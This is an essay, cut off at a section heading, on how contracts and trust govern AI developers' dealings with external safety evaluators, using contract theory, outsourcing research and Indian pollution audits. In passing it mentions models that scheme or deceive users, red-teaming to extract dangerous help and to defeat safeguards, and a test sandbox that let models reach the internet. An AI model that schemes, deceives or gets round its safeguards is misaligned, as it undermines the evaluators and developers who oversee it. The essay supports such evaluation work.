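# How AI developers and external safety evaluators are bound: contracts, working relationships and trust

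## Developers, external evaluators and the agreements between them

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Since the early 2020s, several have let outside organisations test their models and, more recently, examine their safety practices. These external evaluators work under negotiated access agreements, which are contracts or memoranda that set what an evaluator may see, do and publish. The parties keep most of these agreements private, and few laws require them.

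### What a safety evaluation tests

A model here is a program that a developer has trained on very large amounts of data and that can write text and code or operate other software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. A model can therefore stop being "frontier" without changing, as the best models improve. The paper defines the frontier by capability rather than training cost because the risks follow more directly from what a model can do.

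A safety evaluation may test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, whether it tends to deceive its users, or whether its safeguards hold under attack. The AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluator, described its methods in 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute gave a model sets of questions and had a second model grade the answers. It also set exercises in which the model had to find a "flag" hidden on a target computer. Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and human uplift studies compared people who had the model's assistance with people who had only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests took a few days, and the most thorough work took several weeks.

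Other evaluations consist mostly of reading. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described a kind of review in which outsiders check a developer's own tests and the reasoning based on them. A reviewer might ask whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The company wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to run that experiment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), so evaluators reviewed the company's methods and results instead. OpenAI changed its procedure in response.

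Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to leave safety evaluation entirely to the developer, even though it knows the model best. A team that has worked closely together may miss problems an outsider would notice, and a company racing to release a product has an interest in finding it safe enough. They have some direct evidence for the first reason, since government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. They rely more on the record of other industries for the second, such as the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they attribute partly to excessive self-certification.

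Another reason for external evaluation, and the one that makes access agreements necessary, is that a developer can't publish everything and let readers judge. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Readers must therefore rely on the word of the developer or of someone who has been given access. External evaluation also has limits. In 2024, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe, and the Forum maintains that outside work complements internal testing but doesn't replace it.

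### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It relies on donations and has accepted no money from AI companies. Apollo Research, another independent research organisation, specialises in detecting "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

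Governments also have their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested models before release. A state body can bring national security knowledge that a charity or company would lack. Other governments do similar work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has nine countries and the European Union as members, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

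The rest are commercial firms, such as Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report of October 2026, Anthropic has been arranging for Faculty to evaluate its models, attack their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended.

### An inspection that the subject arranges

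In an external evaluation of an AI system, the developer is the host, the subject of the inspection and the controller of access. The public is the main beneficiary but is not a party to the agreement. A house survey would be roughly similar if the seller, rather than the buyer, picked the surveyor, decided which rooms to unlock, and could read the report first. The surveyor would also be unpaid, and the buyer would have no contract with anyone.

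METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models. OpenAI offers compensation to all its external evaluators, and some decline it. An evaluator that refuses payment doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. Brundage and colleagues list both funding and reliance on companies' goodwill for access as potential conflicts of interest.

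As a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. A citizen who relies on an evaluator's report has no claim against the developer for removing a page, and usually can't find out what the contract allowed. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the definition of "Confidential Information" covers the terms of the agreement itself. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a bespoke, confidential contract that even regulators rarely see. There are some moves towards common terms. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), for instance, mentions AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

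### Contracts and relationships

Business scholars distinguish two ways of holding a partner to its commitments. Contractual governance relies on written terms that either side can enforce in court, such as the rent and notice period in a tenant's lease. Relational governance relies on trust, shared norms, reputation and the value of future dealings. For example, a restaurant's fishmonger could pass off yesterday's cod as fresh on a busy evening, but he doesn't because the chef will order again tomorrow and talks to other chefs.

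Like most working relationships, those between developers and evaluators involve both contracts and trust. It is harder to say which of their promises to each other a contract can secure and which depend on the relationship. The answer matters to outsiders because they can check a written term if they have seen the contract, whereas trust between two organisations is very hard for them to inspect.

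An access agreement has at least nine matters to settle.

| Matter | What the parties have to settle | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which model or practice the evaluator examines, and for which risks | NDTV reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report |
| Access | Black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs) or white-box access (also inspecting the model's internals), and to which checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model from some point in its training | The AI Security Institute wanted a version that answers even harmful requests, and the ability to switch safeguards off |
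| Staff contact | Whom the evaluator may question, how often, and what use it may make of the answers | The AI Security Institute wanted regular technical discussions with the staff who had most experience of evaluating the model |
| Security | How the evaluator protects the model and contains its own tests | The Frontier Model Forum expects evaluators to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it |
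| Confidentiality | What the evaluator must keep secret, and for how long | One excerpt from OpenAI ends the duty after two years, except for trade secrets |
| Publication | Whether the developer holds an approval right (the power to stop a report) or only a redaction right (the power to remove specified kinds of information without blocking the rest) | OpenAI has required written approval; NDTV reports that Anthropic may only redact METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices |
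| Conflicts of interest | Which ties disqualify an evaluator, and which it must disclose | Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate |
| Payment | Money, free use of models, both or neither | OpenAI makes no payment contingent on the results |
| Exit | How either side may end the arrangement, and what becomes of unfinished findings | The excerpts from OpenAI contain no term on this |

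### From first contact to published report

In a typical case, a developer plans to release a model in six weeks and writes to a nonprofit evaluator to ask whether it would like to test the model. In most cases no statute or earlier contract requires the developer to ask, so the invitation is a matter of goodwill.

The developer and the evaluator sign a non-disclosure agreement before the evaluator learns anything of substance. The agreement creates a broad duty but says little about how to meet it. One of OpenAI's excerpts obliges the evaluator to take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect confidential information, and the only specific requirement it gives is to have procedures against unauthorised use and disclosure. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows how detailed an evaluator's own measures can be. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity.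 It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers working on that evaluation may see the model's outputs. New staff go through mock questioning and learn not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model, because enough denials would reveal by elimination which models it has. The developer can ask for a description of these measures, but it is trusting the evaluator to follow them day to day.

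A contract can also set scope and access by naming the checkpoint, the risks under study and the date testing starts, but this can still leave testing time unprotected. The AI Security Institute prepares its experiments, and even drafts of its reports, before a model arrives so that it can begin at once. If the checkpoint still comes two weeks late and the release date doesn't move, the slower and more thorough tests get dropped. Neither side has broken the agreement unless it set a minimum testing period.

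During testing, the evaluator needs help from the developer's staff. The agreement can require a weekly call, but it can't ensure that an engineer will mention, unprompted, that the model does much better on long tasks when the instructions take a certain form. The engineer may not realise that the evaluator doesn't know this. Such know-how, which people use but have not written down and often could not write down in full, is called tacit knowledge. An evaluator without it may underestimate the model's capabilities.

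Evaluators also need to keep their test questions confidential. If the developer keeps a record of the questions, they could end up in the training data of later models, and a good score would then mean little. The AI Security Institute has therefore discussed guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and OpenAI has agreed to retain no data in some evaluations. It is unclear how an evaluator testing a model remotely would find out that the developer had broken such a promise.

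Evaluators can also make mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2026 that one of its testing partners, the security firm Irregular, had misconfigured a test environment that it meant to isolate from the internet, so the models under test could reach the public internet. An agreement can specify who is responsible for such an error and how quickly they must report it. But whether the firm reports it within the first hour, before knowing how serious it is, depends a good deal on how the firm expects the developer to react.

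The evaluator then writes its report and sends the draft to the developer. OpenAI says it reviews these drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published is broader. It requires "review and approval in writing" before any publication and doesn't specify grounds for refusal or a deadline. The full agreements may include both. Under the published wording, though, an evaluator who expects prompt and fair approval is relying on OpenAI's stated principles and past conduct, which includes letting METR, Apollo Research and Irregular publish reports on its models.

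Usually, either the developer summarises the findings in its system card, the document on tests and risks that accompanies a new model, or the evaluator publishes a report under its own name. Brundage and colleagues found the system cards uneven, with methods often missing and some evaluators unnamed. An evaluator can avoid negotiating with the developer by waiting until a model is public, but it then sees little more than any other user. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, as done without company involvement.

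Once the report is published, the developer has few written obligations. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* records that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude carried no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to release. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluations remain one-off snapshots, and that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to the new version. The evaluator needs another invitation to see the next model. The prospect of one gives both sides a reason to behave well, since the evaluator wants access and the developer wants the endorsement of an evaluator that readers trust. It also gives the evaluator a reason to state unwelcome findings mildly, and readers who have only the published report cannot tell whether it did.

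## 1963 to 2002: the theory of contracts that cannot be written in full

A developer that has promised to publish an evaluator's report may publish an unflattering one because it wants the evaluator to come back, even though a court might well not enforce the promise. Legal scholars and economists have studied such promises since the 1960s, mostly between manufacturers and their suppliers. Their work explains why contracts have gaps and who benefits from those gaps. It also gives a condition under which a party will keep its word without a court to compel it.

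### How manufacturers used their contracts

*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reported interviews with 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, called the findings preliminary and warned that the sample could be biased, since 17 of the companies made machinery and none made food or textiles.

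Macaulay counted a deal as contractual to the extent that the parties planned for contingencies and could use legal sanctions against each other. The deals he studied often involved little of either. Many companies printed standard terms on the back of their order forms, but the seller would reply on its own form with different terms, and usually nobody compared the two. One packaging manufacturer checked its orders for five days in each of four years and found that it had failed to agree terms or form a binding contract in 59.5% to 75% of them, depending on the year.

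Even companies with a detailed agreement often ignored it when something went wrong. The law entitled a seller to its lost profit if a buyer cancelled an order, yet all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers he asked about disputes had been involved in a contract case that went through trial.

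They could manage without the law because they had other ways to punish bad behaviour. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and an unhappy customer could order elsewhere and complain about the seller at the next trade association meeting. A lawsuit would probably end the relationship and might not recover much money. The economist Oliver Williamson later cited Macaulay as evidence that businesses settle most contractual disputes privately (quoted in Klein, 2013, *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*).

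Despite these findings, an AI evaluator may need a detailed contract. A buyer can usually test a machine part against its specification, and Macaulay thought this left little room for honest disagreement. But whether a model's behaviour amounts to deception is a matter of judgement, and a developer may sincerely believe that an evaluator has got it wrong. Macaulay also found that companies were more inclined to plan carefully when the work was long and complex or when a failure would do great harm, as is often the case with safety evaluations.

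Ian Macneil, a legal scholar, developed a broader theory of such relationships in the 1970s. They ranged from discrete transactions, such as a driver buying petrol from a stranger, to long relationships in which people's obligations come largely from shared norms and how they have treated each other, and the written contract is only one source among several. The economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy took the word "relational" from Macneil but narrowed its meaning in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2001), which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2002. They define a relational contract as an informal agreement that the parties keep because their future dealings are valuable. They point out that such an agreement needn't be vague, and that the parties often need to understand it clearly.

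### Hold-up and the right to exclude

An incomplete contract is one that cannot state what should happen in every case that matters. Making it longer may not help. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that still had important gaps, which the two sides covered informally. Gaps remain because nobody can foresee everything and drafting is expensive. Two parties may also both see that something has gone wrong but be unable to prove it to a judge. An evaluator and a developer might both know that an engineer's answers on the weekly call were useless, but a clause requiring "useful answers" would be hard to enforce.

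Gaps in a contract become more dangerous once one side has made a specific investment, meaning one that is worth much more in this relationship than anywhere else. Suppose an evaluator spends 100 on software that works only with one developer's internal systems, and expects the resulting research to be worth 150. Before spending the money, the evaluator would reject any deal that left it with less than 100. Afterward it can't get the 100 back, so even a deal worth 30 is better than walking away. The developer can now cut the testing time or press for changes to the draft.

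Economists call this hold-up. Williamson made it central to his theory of the firm, and Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian developed a similar argument in 1978. Williamson used "opportunism" to mean the readiness to exploit a partner in this way, by deceit if necessary. Even if nobody behaves opportunistically, an evaluator that fears hold-up may never build the software.

The larger party can also be vulnerable. Macaulay noted that a giant company may depend on a small supplier once production has started, because it has no time to find another. A developer that has announced a release date and is waiting for one evaluator's results could be in a similar position if it won't release the model without them.

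Williamson and Klein's group saw merging the two firms as a way to reduce hold-up, but a safety evaluator can't merge with a developer without losing its independence. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) is a more useful starting point because it addresses who decides what the contract doesn't cover. Building on earlier work by Hart and Sanford Grossman, it gives that power to whoever owns the asset, and defines ownership narrowly as the right to exclude others from using it. Schmitz, a later contributor to this literature, describes the approach as modern economic theory's leading answer to why some transactions take place inside firms and others in markets.

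Hart and Moore illustrate the idea with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that only one customer, a tycoon, will pay for, and the service would be worth 240 to the tycoon. They can't sign a long-term contract, so they must bargain over the 240 after the chef has trained. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split gives him 80, which is less than his training cost, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon. He gets 120 and therefore trains. The training is worth more than it costs in both cases, but whether the chef trains depends on who owns the yacht and can exclude him from it.

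An external evaluator is in much the same position as the chef. Its preparation is useful only if the developer lets it use the model, which gives the developer power over an organisation it doesn't employ. If the access agreement doesn't cover a question about the model, such as whether the evaluator may run an extra week of tests, the developer decides.

Control of the report is a separate matter. An evaluator that may publish anything the contract doesn't forbid benefits when the contract doesn't mention publication, whereas a right of approval lets the developer decide. The yacht comparison is imperfect, however, because everyone who values the chef's cooking takes part in the bargaining, while the public isn't included when a developer and an evaluator negotiate.

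### When an unwritten promise holds

The chef and the tycoon bargain only once, but Baker and colleagues studied parties who expect to deal with each other repeatedly. In their model, a buyer promises a supplier a bonus for high quality, which both can observe but neither can prove in court. If either breaks the promise, the other never again relies on an unwritten agreement with that party.

Let G be the one-off gain from breaking a promise. Let V be the value of the relationship per period, over and above the party's best alternative, and let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the party gives the next period compared with the present one. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that there will be no next period. Breaking the promise costs the party V in the next period, which is worth δV today, then δ²V for the period after that, and so on for ever. The sum of this series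 is δV/(1−δ), so the party keeps its promise if

G ≤ δV/(1−δ).

Baker and colleagues write the condition with an interest rate r, where 1/r equals δ/(1−δ). Rearranging the condition gives δ ≥ G/(G+V), so G/(G+V) is the smallest weight on the future that will sustain the promise.

Suppose a developer has informally promised an evaluator that it will allow any accurate report to be published. The numbers here are illustrative, and a period is one model release. Working with a trusted evaluator is worth 2 more per release to the developer than its best alternative, and the discount factor δ is 0.8, so the future relationship is worth 0.8 × 2 / 0.2 = 8. If suppressing an unflattering report would gain the developer 5, it will allow publication, because 5 is less than 8.

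Suppose an evaluator has promised its readers candour but could soften a report to secure its next invitation. Softening is worth 3. A reputation for candour is worth 1 per release and δ is 0.9, so the reputation's future value is 9. But the condition assumes that the injured party notices the breach, and readers may not, so the 9 must be multiplied by the chance that they find out. If that chance is one half, the evaluator's expected loss from softening is 4.5, which is more than the 3 it would gain, so it stays candid.

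| Situation | Gain from breaking the promise | Future value at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, ordinary release | 5 | 8 | Publishes |
| Developer, race to release | 10 | 8 | Suppresses |
| Developer, no alternative evaluator | 5 | 12 | Publishes |
| Developer, serious one-off incident | 30 | 8 | Suppresses |
| Evaluator, ordinary release | 3 | 4.5 | Stays candid |
| Evaluator, race to release | 5 | 4.5 | Softens |
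| Evaluator, no rival, same chance of discovery | 1 | 4.5 | Stays candid |
| Evaluator, no rival, one-in-ten chance of discovery | 1 | 0.9 | Softens |
| Evaluator, incident kept quiet | 8 | 4.5 | Softens |
| Evaluator, incident under public investigation | 8 | 9 | Stays candid |

A race raises the developer's gain from suppressing a report because any delay hurts the developer more. It may also reduce δ, since a company that fears falling behind has less reason to plan for later releases. At a δ of 0.6, the future relationship is worth only 3, and the developer would suppress even the report it published in the ordinary case. The evaluator also comes under pressure, because a hurried developer is more likely to drop a partner that might delay a launch.

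If there is no other credible evaluator, losing this one hurts the developer more. In the table, V rises from 2 to 3, which would be enough to sustain the promise even during the race. This works only if releasing a model with no outside evaluation would hurt the developer. The evaluator also has less to fear from being candid when the developer can't easily replace it. But it has no rival whose findings might expose a soft report, so the chance of discovery may fall, and in the table this can reverse the result.

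An incident is a harder test because one report may suddenly matter far more than all the previous ones. With V at 2, the developer would need a δ of about 0.94 to resist a gain of 30. Baker and colleagues require their condition to hold for every possible outcome, including the most tempting. Years of good conduct on routine reports are therefore rather weak evidence of what a developer will do with a disastrous one. For the evaluator, much depends on whether other people are investigating the same incident.

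More choice of evaluators doesn't necessarily make developers more trustworthy. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre alternative can destroy a better unwritten arrangement, because a party that breaks its word can fall back on the alternative. If a more compliant evaluator became available and V for the developer fell from 2 to 1, the future relationship would be worth 4, and the developer would suppress the ordinary report.

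The model also assumes that the punishment is permanent. If the evaluator stayed away for two releases and then returned, the developer would lose only 1.6 + 1.28 = 2.88, less than the 5 it gained. Evaluators that badly want access may struggle to stay away even that long.

In the model, the buyer and supplier can use a fixed payment to share the benefits of cooperation. If only one of them is strongly tempted to cheat, the payment can give that party more to lose. Cooperation then requires only that the combined value of their future dealings outweigh their combined temptation. METR takes no payment for evaluations, so it and a developer can't easily make this adjustment. They might trade other benefits, such as deeper access, but otherwise the value of future dealings to each party has to outweigh that party's own temptation.

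Ownership also affects how tempting it is to break an informal promise. Suppose a buyer has promised to pay 9 for a component worth 10 to the buyer and 4 to anyone else. If the supplier owns the component and the buyer breaks the promise, they renegotiate and settle halfway between the two values, at 7, so the buyer saves 2. If the buyer already owns the component, the buyer can take it without paying and save the full 9. An evaluator that may publish without approval has protection similar to that of the supplier who owns the component, because it can still publish its report after the relationship breaks down.

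A developer may be able to break an unwritten promise without breaching its contract. According to Baker and colleagues, Benjamin Klein stressed that a firm may renege on an informal understanding by enforcing the written terms. A developer with an approval clause as open-ended as the one OpenAI published could informally promise to correct only factual errors, then withhold approval for some other reason. The evaluator would probably have no legal claim.

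### Know-how that people cannot write down

Even a developer that keeps every promise may fail to pass on the tacit knowledge that an evaluator needs. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, observed that skilled people often can't state the rules they follow. Few cyclists could tell you that they keep their balance by steering slightly towards the side on which they are falling, and learning this rule from a book won't enable anyone to ride.

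Tacit knowledge is hard to pass between organisations because the people who have it may not know which parts of their work matter. Newcomers usually learn it by watching, trying and asking, which takes many conversations. Documents help less than one might expect because people leave out whatever seems too obvious to write down. Confidentiality rules make this harder when the learner works for another organisation.

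Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied why one unit of a company so often fails to adopt a practice that works well in another, even though legal and confidentiality obstacles are smaller within a company. He surveyed eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox, about 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as software development procedures. He sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party, and received 271 back, a 61% response rate.

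Szulanski measured nine possible barriers to transfer and five kinds of difficulty, which covered the stages of a transfer and its overall result. He then used canonical correlation, which weights the barriers and the difficulties so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. The largest barrier weight, 0.53, was for the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise and use new knowledge, which depends largely on what the recipient already knows. The next largest were 0.34 for causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about why the practice works, and 0.33 for a laborious, distant relationship between the units. Lack of motivation had smaller weights, 0.18 for the recipient and 0.05 for the source.

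He concluded that companies had blamed unwillingness to share or learn too much. The evidence is suggestive, but the main analysis could use only 87 of the 271 questionnaires because many respondents had skipped questions about outcomes. The same three barriers ranked highest in a second analysis of 142 questionnaires, though Szulanski thought that sample might be too small for the other weights to be reliable. He couldn't show causation, and his data mostly excluded transfers that companies had abandoned.

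His choice of companies may also have made motivation look less important than it is, because they had strong incentives to share good practices and were already trying to do so. An AI developer has reasons to withhold information from an outsider who may criticize it publicly, so motivation probably matters more in that relationship than it did inside Chevron.

The other findings are easier to apply to evaluation. An evaluator will learn little from meetings with engineers unless it has enough expertise to ask good questions. Causal ambiguity means that an engineer may know that certain instructions improve a model's performance without knowing why, or whether they will work in the evaluator's tests. A close relationship discourages cheating, and it also gives each side more chances to notice what the other is missing, because they talk often and easily.

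### Whether contracts crowd out trust

Scholars disagree about whether detailed contracts and such relationships are substitutes, where more of one leaves less need or room for the other, or complements, where each makes the other work better.

Macaulay supplied much of the case for substitutes. Some of the business people he interviewed objected that detailed planning showed a lack of trust and led each side to do only what the contract required. Others cared more about keeping their own flexibility, and welcomed some vagueness so that they could negotiate once circumstances were clear. An evaluator that demands a penalty for every late checkpoint may get its checkpoints on time but find that the developer's engineers have stopped volunteering advice.

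A more formal argument doesn't depend on anyone taking offence. V measures how much better the relationship is than the party's best alternative, and a good written contract can improve that alternative. If the contract still gave the developer in the earlier example a benefit of 1 per release after trust had broken down, the relationship would be worth only 1 more than the alternative, and the developer would suppress the ordinary report. The contract would have weakened the unwritten promise by reducing what the developer would lose in a falling-out.

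In the argument for complements, a written term changes the other side of the inequality by reducing the gain from cheating. During the race, suppressing a report was worth 10 to the developer and the future relationship was worth 8. If the agreement allowed only specified redactions, and breaching it carried an expected legal cost of 4, the net gain from suppression would fall to 6. That is less than the relationship was worth, so the developer would publish.

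Written terms also help people agree on whether anyone has broken a promise. An attorney and an auditor both told Macaulay that most contract disputes came from ambiguous specifications. He also found that a detailed contract could help departments in a large company communicate, because the production manager could read what the sales department had agreed to. Large AI developers have a similar need, since the security team that grants access may never have met the evaluator or heard what a colleague promised.

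Bozovic and Hadfield found companies that relied on informal enforcement, like those Macaulay studied, but, unlike them, used formal contracts heavily. These companies tailored their contracts at the start, consulted them when problems arose, often amended them and took legal advice. The sample was small, and the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

Some economists have also moved away from the focus on hold-up. *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (2002) emphasises how relationships help firms adapt as circumstances change, and Gibbons, Baker and Murphy later studied how formal contracts might make adapting easier. An access agreement could, for instance, require the parties to meet within two days of a serious incident and let them decide at the meeting what the evaluator should examine.

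Both arguments can be right, because different clauses do different things. A term that leaves the party most tempted to cheat well off after a breakdown will weaken trust, while one that limits the temptation or defines a breach will tend to support it. Researchers have since tested the question statistically in outsourcing and other industries. For AI evaluation, the case for clear written terms on publication seems strong, because a developer is most tempted to suppress a report when the relationship is least able to restrain it. Those terms would do more good if they were public, because breaking a promise can damage a developer's reputation only if other people know what it promised.

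## From 2002: what studies of outsourcing and auditing found

For decades, the argument over whether detailed contracts drive out trust rested mainly on interviews and theory. From 2002, researchers surveyed hundreds and then thousands of business relationships, and usually found detailed contracts and trust together. Those surveys mostly measure how well a partnership works for the partners. An external evaluator must also be honest with people outside the partnership, and the strongest evidence on that comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India.

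### Contracts and trust in outsourced services

A company that hires an outside firm to run its computer systems can't specify everything in advance and may struggle to judge the work. For *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) surveyed senior managers about such deals. Managers who had tailored their contracts more closely to the deal also tended to report closer relationships with their suppliers, and the combination was associated with better results. Poppo and Zenger argued that contracts made expectations and procedures clear, but that trust and information sharing had to cover whatever the contracts left out.

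Zenger explained his reasoning in *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, an article from his university, WashU. A company that writes down whatever it can has less left to take on trust, so it trusts its partner more readily with the rest. Zenger thought that managers who say they never look at the contract, as some of Macaulay's did, are describing an established relationship, and that the contract may have been vital when it began. If he is right, an unknown evaluator needs a detailed access agreement more than METR does. Zenger also argued, partly from laboratory games, that contracts make it easier to leave one partner and risk working with another.

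A survey of this kind captures each relationship at one moment, but *Learning to Contract* (Mayer and Argyres, 2004) followed two companies in the personal computer industry through 11 successive contracts, signed between 1989 and 1997. The structure of the contracts changed in many ways that changes in the assets at risk could not fully explain, and Mayer and Argyres concluded that the companies had been learning how to contract with each other. One pair of companies can't show how common such learning is, but it could plausibly happen in AI evaluation. If a developer delivered a checkpoint late, for example, both sides might add a minimum testing period to their next agreement. If that agreement is confidential, other evaluators can't copy the clause and may think of it only after losing testing time themselves.

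Later studies suggest that contracts and relationships help in different ways. Liu and colleagues surveyed both sides of 225 partnerships between manufacturers and distributors in China. Transactional mechanisms such as contracts did more to restrain opportunism, while relational ones did more to improve performance, and using both worked better than using either alone. *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing* (2012), by Rai and colleagues, examined 335 ventures in which a client had outsourced a business process such as payroll. Both kinds of governance helped to explain client satisfaction, but relational factors mattered more.

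The type of contract also matters. A fixed-price contract sets one price for a defined piece of work, whereas a time-and-materials contract pays for whatever hours and supplies the work requires. *An Empirical Analysis of the Contractual and Information Structures*, a study of 134 outsourcing relationships, found that clients and providers exchanged more information under time-and-materials contracts, and that the exchange improved performance more. A safety evaluation is closer to time-and-materials work, because an odd result in the first week may change what is worth testing in the third. Regular contact with the developer's staff is therefore probably more useful than it would be for a fixed set of tests.

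*Export Relational Governance and Control Mechanisms* (2015) separates control over results from control over how the partner works. Among exporters, controlling results complemented a close relationship, while controlling how the partner worked undermined it. The distinction is useful for AI evaluation, although exporting is a very different activity. An agreement could require the evaluator to deliver a report on stated risks by a certain date without giving the developer a say over each test.

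*Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms*, a study of technology development projects, found that companies that expect to deal with each other again don't generally drop formal terms, even when they could rely on the relationship and doing so would be cheaper.

### What the combined studies show

*Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. Relationships with more contractual governance tended to have more trust and stronger shared norms. Contracts, trust and norms were jointly associated with greater satisfaction, better performance and less opportunism. The link between contracts and both trust and norms varied with the country's institutions, the type and length of the relationship,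 and how the researchers had measured contracts. Overall, the results favour the view that contracts and trust complement each other.

A second meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances* by Krishnan, Geyskens and Steenkamp, had less encouraging results for contracts. It used data on more than 15,000 alliances in 82 samples, and distinguished behavioural uncertainty (difficulty telling whether a partner is doing its part) from environmental uncertainty (difficulty predicting the conditions around the alliance). Contracts worked best when behavioural uncertainty was low to moderate and environmental uncertainty was moderate to high. When both were high, or both low, contracts harmed the alliance's performance.

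In AI evaluation, conduct is probably hard to check and the environment unstable, since an evaluator can't easily tell whether an engineer has been candid and models change within months. If the finding carries over, longer, more detailed contracts could make the collaboration worse. Trust may not fully compensate, because it worked best where a partner's conduct was hard to check but the environment was stable. However, the finding concerns how well alliances perform for their members, so a clause that stops a developer from suppressing a report may be worth having even if the collaboration becomes less pleasant.

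Connelly and colleagues (2018) combined studies of trust in a partner's competence and trust in its integrity. Both made relationships between organisations more efficient, but trust in integrity had the larger effect. For an external evaluator, integrity can mean keeping confidences and raising problems privately, which a developer may value. It can also mean reporting those problems, which the public needs, and the two sometimes conflict.

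### What survey data cannot show

Nearly all these studies are correlational. The researchers observed which companies had detailed contracts and which had close relationships, but didn't control either. Trust may have made companies willing to spend months on a contract, or the contract may have made them trust each other. Pooling 149 studies doesn't show which caused the other if most of them have this same weakness.

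The hazards of a deal may also produce both complex contracts and close relationships. Cao, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the standard theory, in which companies write more complex contracts when a deal exposes them to more hazards, such as equipment that is useful only to one partner. Companies can also respond to these hazards by building a closer relationship, so complex contracts and closeness would tend to appear together even if neither affected the other.

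Suppose there are 50 risky deals and 50 safe ones. Among the risky deals, 80% have a detailed contract and 80% have a close relationship. Among the safe ones, only 20% have each. Within each group, a deal with a detailed contract is no more likely than any other to have a close relationship. Across all 100 deals, though, 34 of the 50 with detailed contracts (68%) have close relationships, compared with 16 of the 50 without (32%). This difference comes entirely from mixing risky and safe deals. Researchers can adjust only for the hazards they have measured.

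Surveys can also mislead when one manager rates the contract, the relationship and the results, because a good week at work may raise all three scores. Liu's team reduced this problem by questioning both sides. A survey of current partners will also miss many relationships that ended badly.

The main difficulty in applying these surveys to AI evaluation is that they measure client satisfaction. That is a sensible sign of success in payroll outsourcing, because the client is the one who needs the work. In an audit, however, the client may be most satisfied with an auditor who overlooks something.

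### Pollution audits in Gujarat before the trial

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants in one of India's most industrial states. Its inspections seemed to be failing, so in 1996 the state's High Court added a system of outside audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the board.

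The rules looked strict. An audit team needed four members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and it had to be recertified every two years. It could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

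Hardly anyone believed the audit results. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or roughly $200 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants that disclosed a price had paid an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave most of them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board wasn't acting on them, but the court refused.

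### The new rules and the back-checks

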